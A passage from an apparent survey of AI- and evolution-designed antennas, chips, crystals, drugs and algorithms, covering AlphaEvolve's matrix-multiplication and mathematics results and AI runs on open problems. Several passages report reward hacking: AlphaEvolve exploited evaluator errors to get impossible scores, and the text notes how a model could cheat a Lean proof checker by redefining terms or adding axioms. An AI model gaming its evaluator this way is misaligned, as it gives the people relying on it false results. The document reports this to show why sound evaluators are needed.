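The first design never flew because NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit while the antenna was going through flight-qualification tests. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of the axis. A symmetrical four-armed antenna radiates nothing straight up, so tuning could not make the first design meet this requirement. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the group limited the new search to antennas with a single arm, and excluded forks because forked antennas had been hard to build accurately. The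 evaluator had a separate target and weight for each angle, and it penalized uneven gain around the axis because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions a minute. Within a month, the group had a new design and a prototype. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the requirements, and it went up with the satellites on March 22, 2006, as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

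On a mock-up of the satellite, two helical antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, one helical and one evolved antenna 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent. The highest figure may describe an arrangement that never flew. According to a note with the 2011 paper's bibliography entry, NASA flew both kinds, and if each satellite carried one of each, the relevant figure is 80 percent. The plots published with these figures also show a different evolved antenna from the one that flew.

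Linden and colleagues estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the helix five. The three months presumably exclude the development of the encoding, which the group had first used to design robots. Adapting the design to a new orbit took a month, which is a more convincing saving because the software already existed by then.

The same laboratory evolved a second antenna, for the communications satellite TDRS-C. The laboratory ran about 150 searches, improved the best result of each by small random changes, and then repeated this step on the best 23. The limits it set allowed nearly 25 million simulations in total. One of the 23 designs exceeded the specification and used one type of element in place of two. The group built this design, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

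### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Engineers still evolve radio hardware, and much of the recent work is on chips. A radio chip contains metal structures that combine, match and filter signals. An engineer usually designs these structures by adjusting a familiar shape, such as a spiral. In inverse design, the engineer specifies only the behavior, and a program searches for a metal pattern that produces it.

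Chenna and Hashemi, in *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, divide the area into a grid of pixels. For a power combiner, which merges the outputs of two amplifiers, the grid has 11 rows and 15 columns, and mirror symmetry leaves 88 pixels to decide. The chip has three usable metal layers and two layers of vertical connections between them, which can be filled in 13 valid ways at each pixel. That gives 13⁸⁸, or about 10⁹⁸, possible patterns. The program looks for

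B* = arg max over B of [ min over f of |S₂₁(f; B)| ]

where B is the pattern, f is a frequency between 20 and 120 GHz, and S₂₁ measures how much of the signal gets through. In other words, it tries to improve the worst frequency. It starts with a plain metal connection, makes six copies of the best pattern so far, flips up to nine random pixels in each, and keeps the best copy if it is an improvement. Each round took about eight minutes on 72 processor threads, nearly all of it spent on electromagnetic simulation. A design took 6 to 10 hours and between 250 and 500 simulations.

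In simulation, the combiners had lower losses, wider bandwidth and smaller areas than the published designs Chenna and Hashemi compared them with. The filters in the same paper are a better test because Tower Semiconductor manufactured them. Their measured performance matched many published filters but fell short of the best hand-designed ones. Chenna and Hashemi fairly respond that they weren't aiming for peak performance, but it's still unknown whether the method could reach it. The two initial filters also relied partly on human design, since the search started from 14 standard filter circuits. More impressively, the search then shrank a later filter's pixels from 10 to 6.5 micrometers in about three days, reducing the area to 42 percent of its previous size with virtually the same measured performance.

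The same approach can produce entire amplifiers. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports chips with a measured peak efficiency above 30 percent and an output above 17.3 dBm (about 54 milliwatts), in less than 0.08 square millimeters. As a rough comparison, *45–100-GHz UWB and W-Band High-Efficiency SiGe Power Amplifiers* describes a conventionally designed amplifier for the same band with a lower peak efficiency, 22.4 percent, but almost twice the output, 20.1 dBm (about 102 milliwatts). A low-noise amplifier in *MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers* achieved a measured gain-bandwidth product above 1 THz while using 26 milliwatts.

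Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, a news article from the researchers' own university, says that the method shortens the design cycle from 6–12 months to between a few days and two weeks. In the article, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi both say they can't explain why the layouts work. This matters more when a filter fails its tests, because an engineer who doesn't understand a layout has little idea what to fix. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) investigates whether a language model can help by reading such a layout as an ordinary circuit and repairing it with small edits.

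Several other groups built and measured machine-designed hardware in 2026:

- Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, combined a neural network with a genetic algorithm to design an amplifier that delivered about 25 watts.
- University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes an amplifier whose matching networks evolved as graphs, so the connections could change as well as the component values. Its peak efficiency was between 40 and 63 percent across the band.
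- Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, trained an image-style generative model that proposes circuit-board designs in seconds. They built two. One replaced a standard filter whose gaps were too narrow to manufacture.

Chenna told Gruet that training data for his multilayer chips would take decades to generate, so his program simulates every candidate. Dreossi and colleagues show that, for a circuit board, a trained model can be much faster than simulation once the training examples have been generated.

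### Google's AlphaChip

A digital processor contains large blocks of memory, called macros, among huge numbers of small logic cells. The positions of the macros affect the chip's wiring length, speed and power consumption. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a neural network to place the macros one at a time. An evaluator scores the completed layout on estimated wire length, wire crowding and density, and the training process uses that score to adjust the network. The network can first be trained on earlier chips, a step called pre-training. The paper reported that the network produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of Google's engineers.

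Google has used the system, later named AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI processors, the TPUs. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the Trillium chip, with wires 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. All three chips went into production, which is strong evidence that the layouts are usable. It doesn't settle whether they are better than the engineers' layouts, because the comparison uses figures from design software and Google has published no measurements of the same chips made with human layouts.

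Outside researchers who tried to reproduce Google's reported advantage did not find it. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and compared it with other methods on open test designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout, generally did better than Google's method, as did a commercial tool. In 2024, Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, criticized the original paper's methods and reporting more broadly.

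Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied later that year in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting that Cheng and colleagues had done no pre-training, had used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors, had stopped training too early, and had tested on older chip technologies. The first objection is serious, since learning from earlier chips was a central claim of the 2021 paper. But simulated annealing needs no pre-training, so a customer would want to see AlphaChip win with pre-training counted in its computing time. A public test on modern chips, with equal computing budgets, would do more to settle the dispute than further papers.

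In 2024 Yunqi Shi and three colleagues won a bronze medal at the Humies Awards for a macro placement method based on a genetic algorithm.

### Predicted crystals and disputed powders

Searches in materials science produce far more candidates, but each candidate is much further from being a physical object. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's GNoME, which generates candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones or by starting from a chemical formula alone. A neural network estimates each crystal's energy, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones and supplies new training data. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with the compounds in earlier databases. About 381,000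 were still stable when they were also compared with one another.

Experimenters had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. This supports GNoME's calculations, but these structures are rediscoveries by the standard used for Aletheia's Erdős answers. In *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were trivial variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements unsuitable for products.

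The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was built to make computer-predicted materials faster by using robots. Software proposes a recipe based on published syntheses, robots mix and heat the powders, and a machine-learning program identifies the product from its X-ray pattern. If the yield is poor, the system tries another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

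Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the X-ray evidence and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assume each element has its own place in the crystal, while in real powders similar elements often share places at random. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as new ordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a human could analyze the X-ray data better but defended the demonstration that a laboratory can run itself. Both can be right, since the robots did make powders at a remarkable rate but the automated analysis wasn't good enough to identify them.

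Laboratories have continued to invest in this kind of testing. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

### A drug for scarred lungs

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. One set of AI tools searched biological data for a protein to target and picked TNIK. Another set generated molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested some of them. The company went from searching for a target to having a drug candidate in about 18 months, and announced the candidate in February 2021.

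*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, June 2025) reports the trial results for 71 patients in China who took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea. On average, the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on the placebo.

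The result is encouraging, but the groups were very small. Only 18 patients took the highest dose, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their improvement ran from about 11 to 186 milliliters. The comparison with human design is also weaker than for the antenna, because the trial tested the drug against a placebo and not against a drug that chemists had designed by hand. The trial shows that an AI-designed molecule can reach patients and may help them, but a larger and longer trial is needed to establish whether this one works well enough for general use.

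### From candidate to tested object

| Case | Finding the candidate | Building and testing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Space Technology 5 antenna | About 10 hours of computing | About three person-months in all, including design and a prototype |
| On-chip filter | About 43 hours | Usually months, for a production run at a foundry |
| AlphaChip layout | Under six hours | Many months, for the rest of the chip's design and its manufacture |
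| GNoME crystals | 381,000 from one project | 58 targets in 17 days at the A-Lab, with the results in dispute |
| Rentosertib | About 18 months | More than four years to published results from a small trial |

The 10-hour figure for the antenna comes from SpaceNews. The rest of the schedule was slow by comparison. In 2003 the group expected a launch in 2004, but the mission was then delayed for longer than all the design work had taken.

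Testing also takes most of the time when it is done in simulation. Chenna and Hashemi's program can flip a few pixels in an instant, but simulating the result takes eight minutes, so a better way of proposing patterns would help only if it reduced the number of simulations. A good simulator still saves far more time than it uses. The measured filters closely matched their simulations, so the group could reject thousands of candidates without manufacturing them.

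Chemists have no equally reliable substitute for making a crystal. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, trying each of GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals once would take about 300 years. Generating crystals faster would only add to this backlog. It could be reduced by a better way to choose which few hundred crystals are worth making, or by more robots if chemists could trust their identifications of what they made.

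Simulators are weakest for medicines, and much of the delay comes from waiting to see how the human body responds. Rentosertib took almost six years from the start of the search to the trial results. An instantaneous search would have shortened this by about a quarter, and patients would still have had to take the drug for 12 weeks.

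## How do language models and evolutionary search find new algorithms together?

A computer can test a new algorithm by running it, so the search doesn't have to wait for a foundry or a clinical trial. Koza's genetic programming altered its programs at random, but in several newer systems a large language model writes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best documented of these and builds on two of the laboratory's earlier systems.

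AlphaTensor (2022) used a neural network that learned by trial and error to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. It contained no language model. For two 4 × 4 matrices, it cut the count from 49 to 47, but only in arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) noted that, for very large matrices, none of AlphaTensor's methods seemed to beat an earlier scheme by A. V. Smirnov.

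FunSearch (2023) put a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm. The model rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, an evaluator scored each version, and the best versions went into later prompts. FunSearch found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch needed millions of answers from the model and did not benefit from larger models.

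### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a program that already runs and an evaluator that scores it. Special comments in the program mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The marked code can be crude at first, such as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

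1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the instructions. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and the code to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so a bad program fails cheaply.
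5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a neural network to recognize images. The prompt includes an earlier version with 79.6 percent accuracy and the current one with 86.2 percent. The model generates edits to two parts of the code at once, enlarging the network and changing the training method to suit. Random alterations would be very unlikely to produce two changes that fit together.

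The database has to keep varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a search that keeps only the top scorers soon fills up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve borrows two older methods from evolutionary computation to prevent this. It keeps the best program of each type, and it divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. In 2025 it used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

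In much of the mathematical work, the evolving program searches for an answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call this "search mode". Each program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but in this mode a single call can lead to millions of tests that each need little computation. In "generalizer mode", the program must solve the problem at every size. This is harder, but a mathematician can often read the result and learn something from it.

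### Where 49 multiplications come from

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, like AlphaTensor's, concerns matrix multiplication. The top left entry in the product of two 2 × 2 matrices A and B is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The other three entries have the same form, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) lists the seven products. The last column gives their values when A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

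| Product | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | −2 |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 24 |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 35 |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −30 |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 65 |
| p₆ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 8 |
| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 22 |

The top left entry is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19, which matches 1·5 + 2·7. The other entries are p₁ + p₂ = 22, p₃ + p₆ = 43 and p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50.

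The same formulas can multiply 4 × 4 matrices if each matrix is divided into four 2 × 2 blocks, which take the place of numbers. This works because the formulas never swap the factors in a product, which can change the result for matrices. The formulas use seven products of blocks, and each product takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

AlphaEvolve found a scheme that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. That saves only 2 percent, but the scheme also works on larger matrices divided into blocks, where the saving compounds. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices take five rounds of division, so the count falls from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million), or by 10 percent. For n × n matrices, the work grows roughly as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Smirnov's older scheme,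 which multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 one with 40 multiplications, gives n^2.774, so AlphaEvolve's scheme set a record for 4 × 4 matrices but not for large ones.

### How the search reached 48

Every scheme of this type has the form

AB = Σ Lₛ(A) · Rₛ(B) · Pₛ, for s = 1 to r

where Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, Rₛ(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and Pₛ is a matrix of weights that distributes the product among the entries of the result. The number of multiplications is r. With r = 48 and 4 × 4 matrices, there are 2,304 weights to find, and the equation has to hold for all possible A and B.

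Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve replaced the program's optimizer, added random noise that faded during the run, and introduced a penalty that pushed the weights towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts and scored it on the lowest r it reached and how often it got there. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers to make sure that a scheme was exact rather than approximate.

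Programs evolved in this way found algorithms for 14 sizes of matrix product that use fewer multiplications than the best previously known. Multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix, for example, took 90 multiplications instead of 93. AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 for two 3 × 3 matrices and 93 for two 5 × 5 matrices.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The setting excludes AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme, which was limited to two-number arithmetic, and some older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, which don't work on blocks. But Dumas and colleagues point out in a footnote that someone had already announced a similar 48-multiplication scheme, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48, although its scheme has turned out to be more useful.

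As AlphaEvolve found it, the scheme uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the scheme could easily add more multiplications than it saved. Dumas and colleagues removed this drawback within weeks by rewriting the scheme in different coordinates. Because AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V, this can be done without changing the scheme's number of multiplications, and the right choice of coordinates made all the weights rational. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) report in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* that the earlier 48-multiplication scheme can't be converted in this way. Their 2026 version of AlphaEvolve's scheme has a better guarantee against rounding errors but needs about 20 percent more arithmetic.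 *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, 2026) addresses the conversion problem in general, with a method that can also prove that a scheme has no version in whole numbers.

Nobody has yet found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 48 multiplications. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed a scheme with 47 as an unsolved problem and described 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. In November, the University of Lille's catalogue entry for the 48-multiplication scheme, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, still gave that number as the best known.

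### What later proofs say about the limits

When a search fails to improve a record, a better answer may or may not exist. In October 2026, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proved that multiplying 3 × 3 matrices requires 23 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, which AlphaTensor used, so no search could have improved that record. The best lower bound that holds in every number system is only 19, and a scheme with fewer than 23 multiplications remains possible for ordinary numbers.

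For very large matrices, the most important recent results are also proofs. They concern how small the exponent can get, regardless of how large the matrices must be before the method becomes faster. Sun (2026), *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, traces the record from Coppersmith and Winograd's 2.376 down to 2.371177 in early 2026. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that an internal OpenAI model lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and that OpenAI followed this on November 24 with a proof that no exact algorithm can go lower. Sun's paper derives an exponent of exactly 2. This contradicts OpenAI's lower bound, so at least one of the two papers must contain an error.

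AlphaEvolve could not have produced a lower bound like OpenAI's, because it searches for examples, and a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm. But an exponent does not determine the best method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, so these results do not affect the 48-multiplication method.

### Fifty problems, then 67

Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Many of the constructions it matched are probably the best possible.

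Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. In an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, two mathematicians who had suggested problems for this test, then worked with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind on a longer list. Their November 2025 study covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), so it fell short on the remaining eight. The share of improvements rose from 20 percent in the first test to 34 percent, but this is only weak evidence that the system had become better, because the two lists overlap and the team had learned a lot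 about how to use AlphaEvolve.

The speed is more impressive than the size of the gains. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team needed only a day or two, without being experts in many of the fields. For one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, and the language model cost a few dollars in total.

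Some gains were large. In one problem, the goal is to find a function for which a certain combination of the function with itself is as close as possible to a flat block, where 1 is a perfect score. The best known example had scored 0.889, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.896 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.902 with a gradient-based method. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient methods, added some techniques of its own, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

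In another case, three AI systems worked in sequence on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller set in three dimensions, a reasoning system called Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

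### Where AlphaEvolve failed or needed help

Georgiev and colleagues failed on their first problem, partly through inexperience. They asked AlphaEvolve to write down a function directly. The evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept exploiting the errors in these estimates by finding wildly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. The team now thinks it should have used search mode and allowed only simple step functions, which the evaluator can score reliably.

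They saw similar cheating elsewhere. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive at 1,000 points, the search can produce a function that dips below zero between them. Using a language model doesn't remove the need for a good evaluator. It is better than random mutation at finding high scores, so it may well be better at finding loopholes too.

On other problems, AlphaEvolve got stuck until a person gave it a hint. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Mathematicians try to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. The record was a set of 128 numbers whose differences cover everything up to 6,166, which gives 128²/6,166, or 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a known construction, Singer difference sets.

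Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. For one problem about sets of points in a plane, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions well short of the best known one. It matched that result after the team told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, and let it search further. For another problem, which involved overlapping thin triangles in a small area, it didn't find a general method as good as Keich's published one until the prompt described Keich's method.

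These hints make the figure of 23 improvements harder to interpret. It counts what AlphaEvolve and four skilled users achieved together, and the difference basis would probably not be among the 23 without them. Georgiev and colleagues are open about this. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better in the hands of someone who knew the subject, and they judge it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. In their view it is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try. (It also seemed to do better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", for reasons the team doesn't understand.)

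The search can also produce valuable results that nobody asked for. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians wanted examples that maximize a measure of complexity in permutation groups, which describe ways to shuffle a set of objects. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of Python. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of objects was a power of two, the code simplified to about five lines, and the group worked out that it was building enormous hypercubes, a structure that experts had overlooked for decades. The program's score reflected only the complexity measure, so the group would have missed this structure if nobody had read the code.

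### Uses outside mathematics

Google began using AlphaEvolve's output in its own data centers before it announced the system. A scheduler there assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while most of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores each available machine, and the job goes to the one with the highest score:

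score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 5 gigabytes free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8 and scores about −9. The lower score is sensible because the job would leave that machine with 18 free processors but only 1 gigabyte of free memory. It comes mostly from the last two terms, whose sum is smallest when c and m are equal.

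Google's engineers evolved the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across all their data centers. Measurements after deployment matched the simulation. By May 2025 the rule had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The percentage is small, but this is the best supported of AlphaEvolve's practical results because Google measured it in operation.

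AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the basic routines for training Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve uses. The routine became 23 percent faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. This work replaced several months of human effort according to Novikov and colleagues, but only weeks according to the announcement.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported results from genomics, power grids and several other fields. The table separates the results in use from those Google has reported only as tests.

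| Application | Reported result | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-center scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources | In use, measured in operation |
| Routine for training Gemini | 23% faster, for 1% less training time | In use |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Included in a chip design |
| Attention routine for running language models | 32% faster | Tested, no deployment reported |
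| Correction of DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | In use by scientists at PacBio |
| Power-grid planning | Workable solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Tested on a model, no deployment reported |
| Circuits for quantum simulations | A tenth of the previous error | Run on Google's Willow quantum processor |

The genomics result improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors made by DNA sequencing machines. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at PacBio, which makes such machines, said that the improvement "unlocks meaningfully higher accuracy rates". He also hopes that researchers might now find hidden disease-causing mutations, but this has not yet been shown.

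In the power-grid case, the task is to decide how much each power station should generate so that supply meets demand cheaply and no line is overloaded. A neural network can produce a plan quickly, but many of its plans break a physical limit, and fixing them takes further computation. AlphaEvolve improved the network, raising the share of workable plans from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The rest would still need repair, and no grid operator is reported to be using the system.

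The chip circuit deserves less credit than it usually gets, because other design software later in the process independently caught the same unnecessary bits, according to Novikov and colleagues. The 2026 announcement describes a more substantial contribution, a "counterintuitive" circuit that Google has built into its next generation of AI chips, but gives no figures for it.

Google also lists results from paying customers but gives few details. FM Logistic found routes that were 10.4 percent more efficient, which saves over 15,000 kilometers a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes totaled only about 145,000 kilometers a year, so they were probably a small part of the company's operations.

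### Fewer samples: LLaMEA and ShinkaEvolve

Koza's search for a low-pass filter went through about 21 million candidates. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Other groups have tried to reduce the number further because each sample costs money and they have smaller budgets than Google.

In 2024, Niki van Stein and Thomas Bäck of Leiden University introduced LLaMEA, which searches for optimization algorithms, general methods for finding the lowest point of an unknown function. The language model writes a complete algorithm, a benchmark program runs it on a standard set of test functions, and the score and any error messages go back to the model for the next attempt. A run takes on the order of 100 calls to the model. Some of the resulting algorithms beat CMA-ES, a leading method designed by people, on test functions with five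 variables.

Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin made three changes to the AlphaEvolve recipe in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), and released their code for anyone to use:

- The choice of parent programs balances proven high scorers against less explored ones.
- A filter rejects new code that is too similar to existing code, before the evaluator spends any time on it.
- When several language models are available, the system learns during the run which of them to call more often. It treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics.

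ShinkaEvolve used about 150 samples to find a better way to pack circles into a square than AlphaEvolve had found. ShinkaEvolve was one of six finalists for the 2026 Humies. The other five entries list older techniques such as genetic programming and differential evolution, so evolutionary search without a language model is still competitive for the field's own prize.

The drop from millions of samples to 150 exaggerates the progress in search methods. Language models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, and packing circles is easier than many of the problems on AlphaEvolve's list. Samples can also involve very different amounts of computation. If each sample is a search program that tests a million arrangements, 150 samples test 150 million candidates, several times as many as Koza's filter required.

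## What happens when AI systems are run on lists of open mathematical problems?

AlphaEvolve needs a problem whose answers a program can score, such as packing spheres, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof that something holds in every case. Since late 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have given AI systems long lists of these problems and checked the answers.

| Run | Problems tried | Reported outcome | Check | Reported effort |
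| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia (Google DeepMind), December 2025 | 700 | 13 answered, five of them with solutions that seemed new at the time | Mathematicians | A week's run, plus expert grading |
| AlphaProof Nexus (Google DeepMind), May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 settled | Lean, with experts checking the statements | A few hundred dollars per success |
| Astra (OpenAI), August 2026 | Undisclosed | 10 results | Lean | About $2,000 for all ten |
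| Unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 families of results | Lean for under half | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

The outcomes cannot be compared directly, because Aletheia's 13 include answers it found in the literature, some of the nine formal statements are parts of a single problem, and OpenAI's 372 families include partial progress.

### From a list to a checked proof

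The AI system receives a statement of each problem, in ordinary language or in a formal language such as Lean. It works on the problem until it has an answer or reaches a limit on time, money or attempts. A person or a program then has to check the answer.

Experts can judge any kind of argument and notice when a proof is trivial or unoriginal, but they are slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. The second round needed 30 referees for 39 submissions on ten problems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

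A proof checker is much faster, but a model could cheat it by proving a slightly different theorem, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or adding the conjecture as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom blocked these tricks in FrontierMath Erdős by using Comparator, a program from Lean's developers. It requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core. But the model has to write everything in Lean, including any standard theorems missing from Lean's library, so it can find a correct argument and still fail.

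Repeated attempts help on some problems but not on others. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, with each attempt costing $47 to $271. It settled three more conjectures in some attempts but not in others. It settled none of another 56 conjectures in 172 completed attempts.

Some of these systems are clearer cases of automated search than others. AlphaProof Nexus is a clear case because it keeps a population of unfinished proofs and builds on the better ones. Aletheia also qualifies, although its evaluator can be wrong. OpenAI's runs are harder to classify. Most of the October problems got a single prompt, so any search took place inside the model's reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the reasoning traces show much of the effort going into verification, so the model seems to test its own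 ideas. OpenAI also searched across the list in a cruder way, by trying thousands of problems and publishing the successes.

### Aletheia and Problem 333

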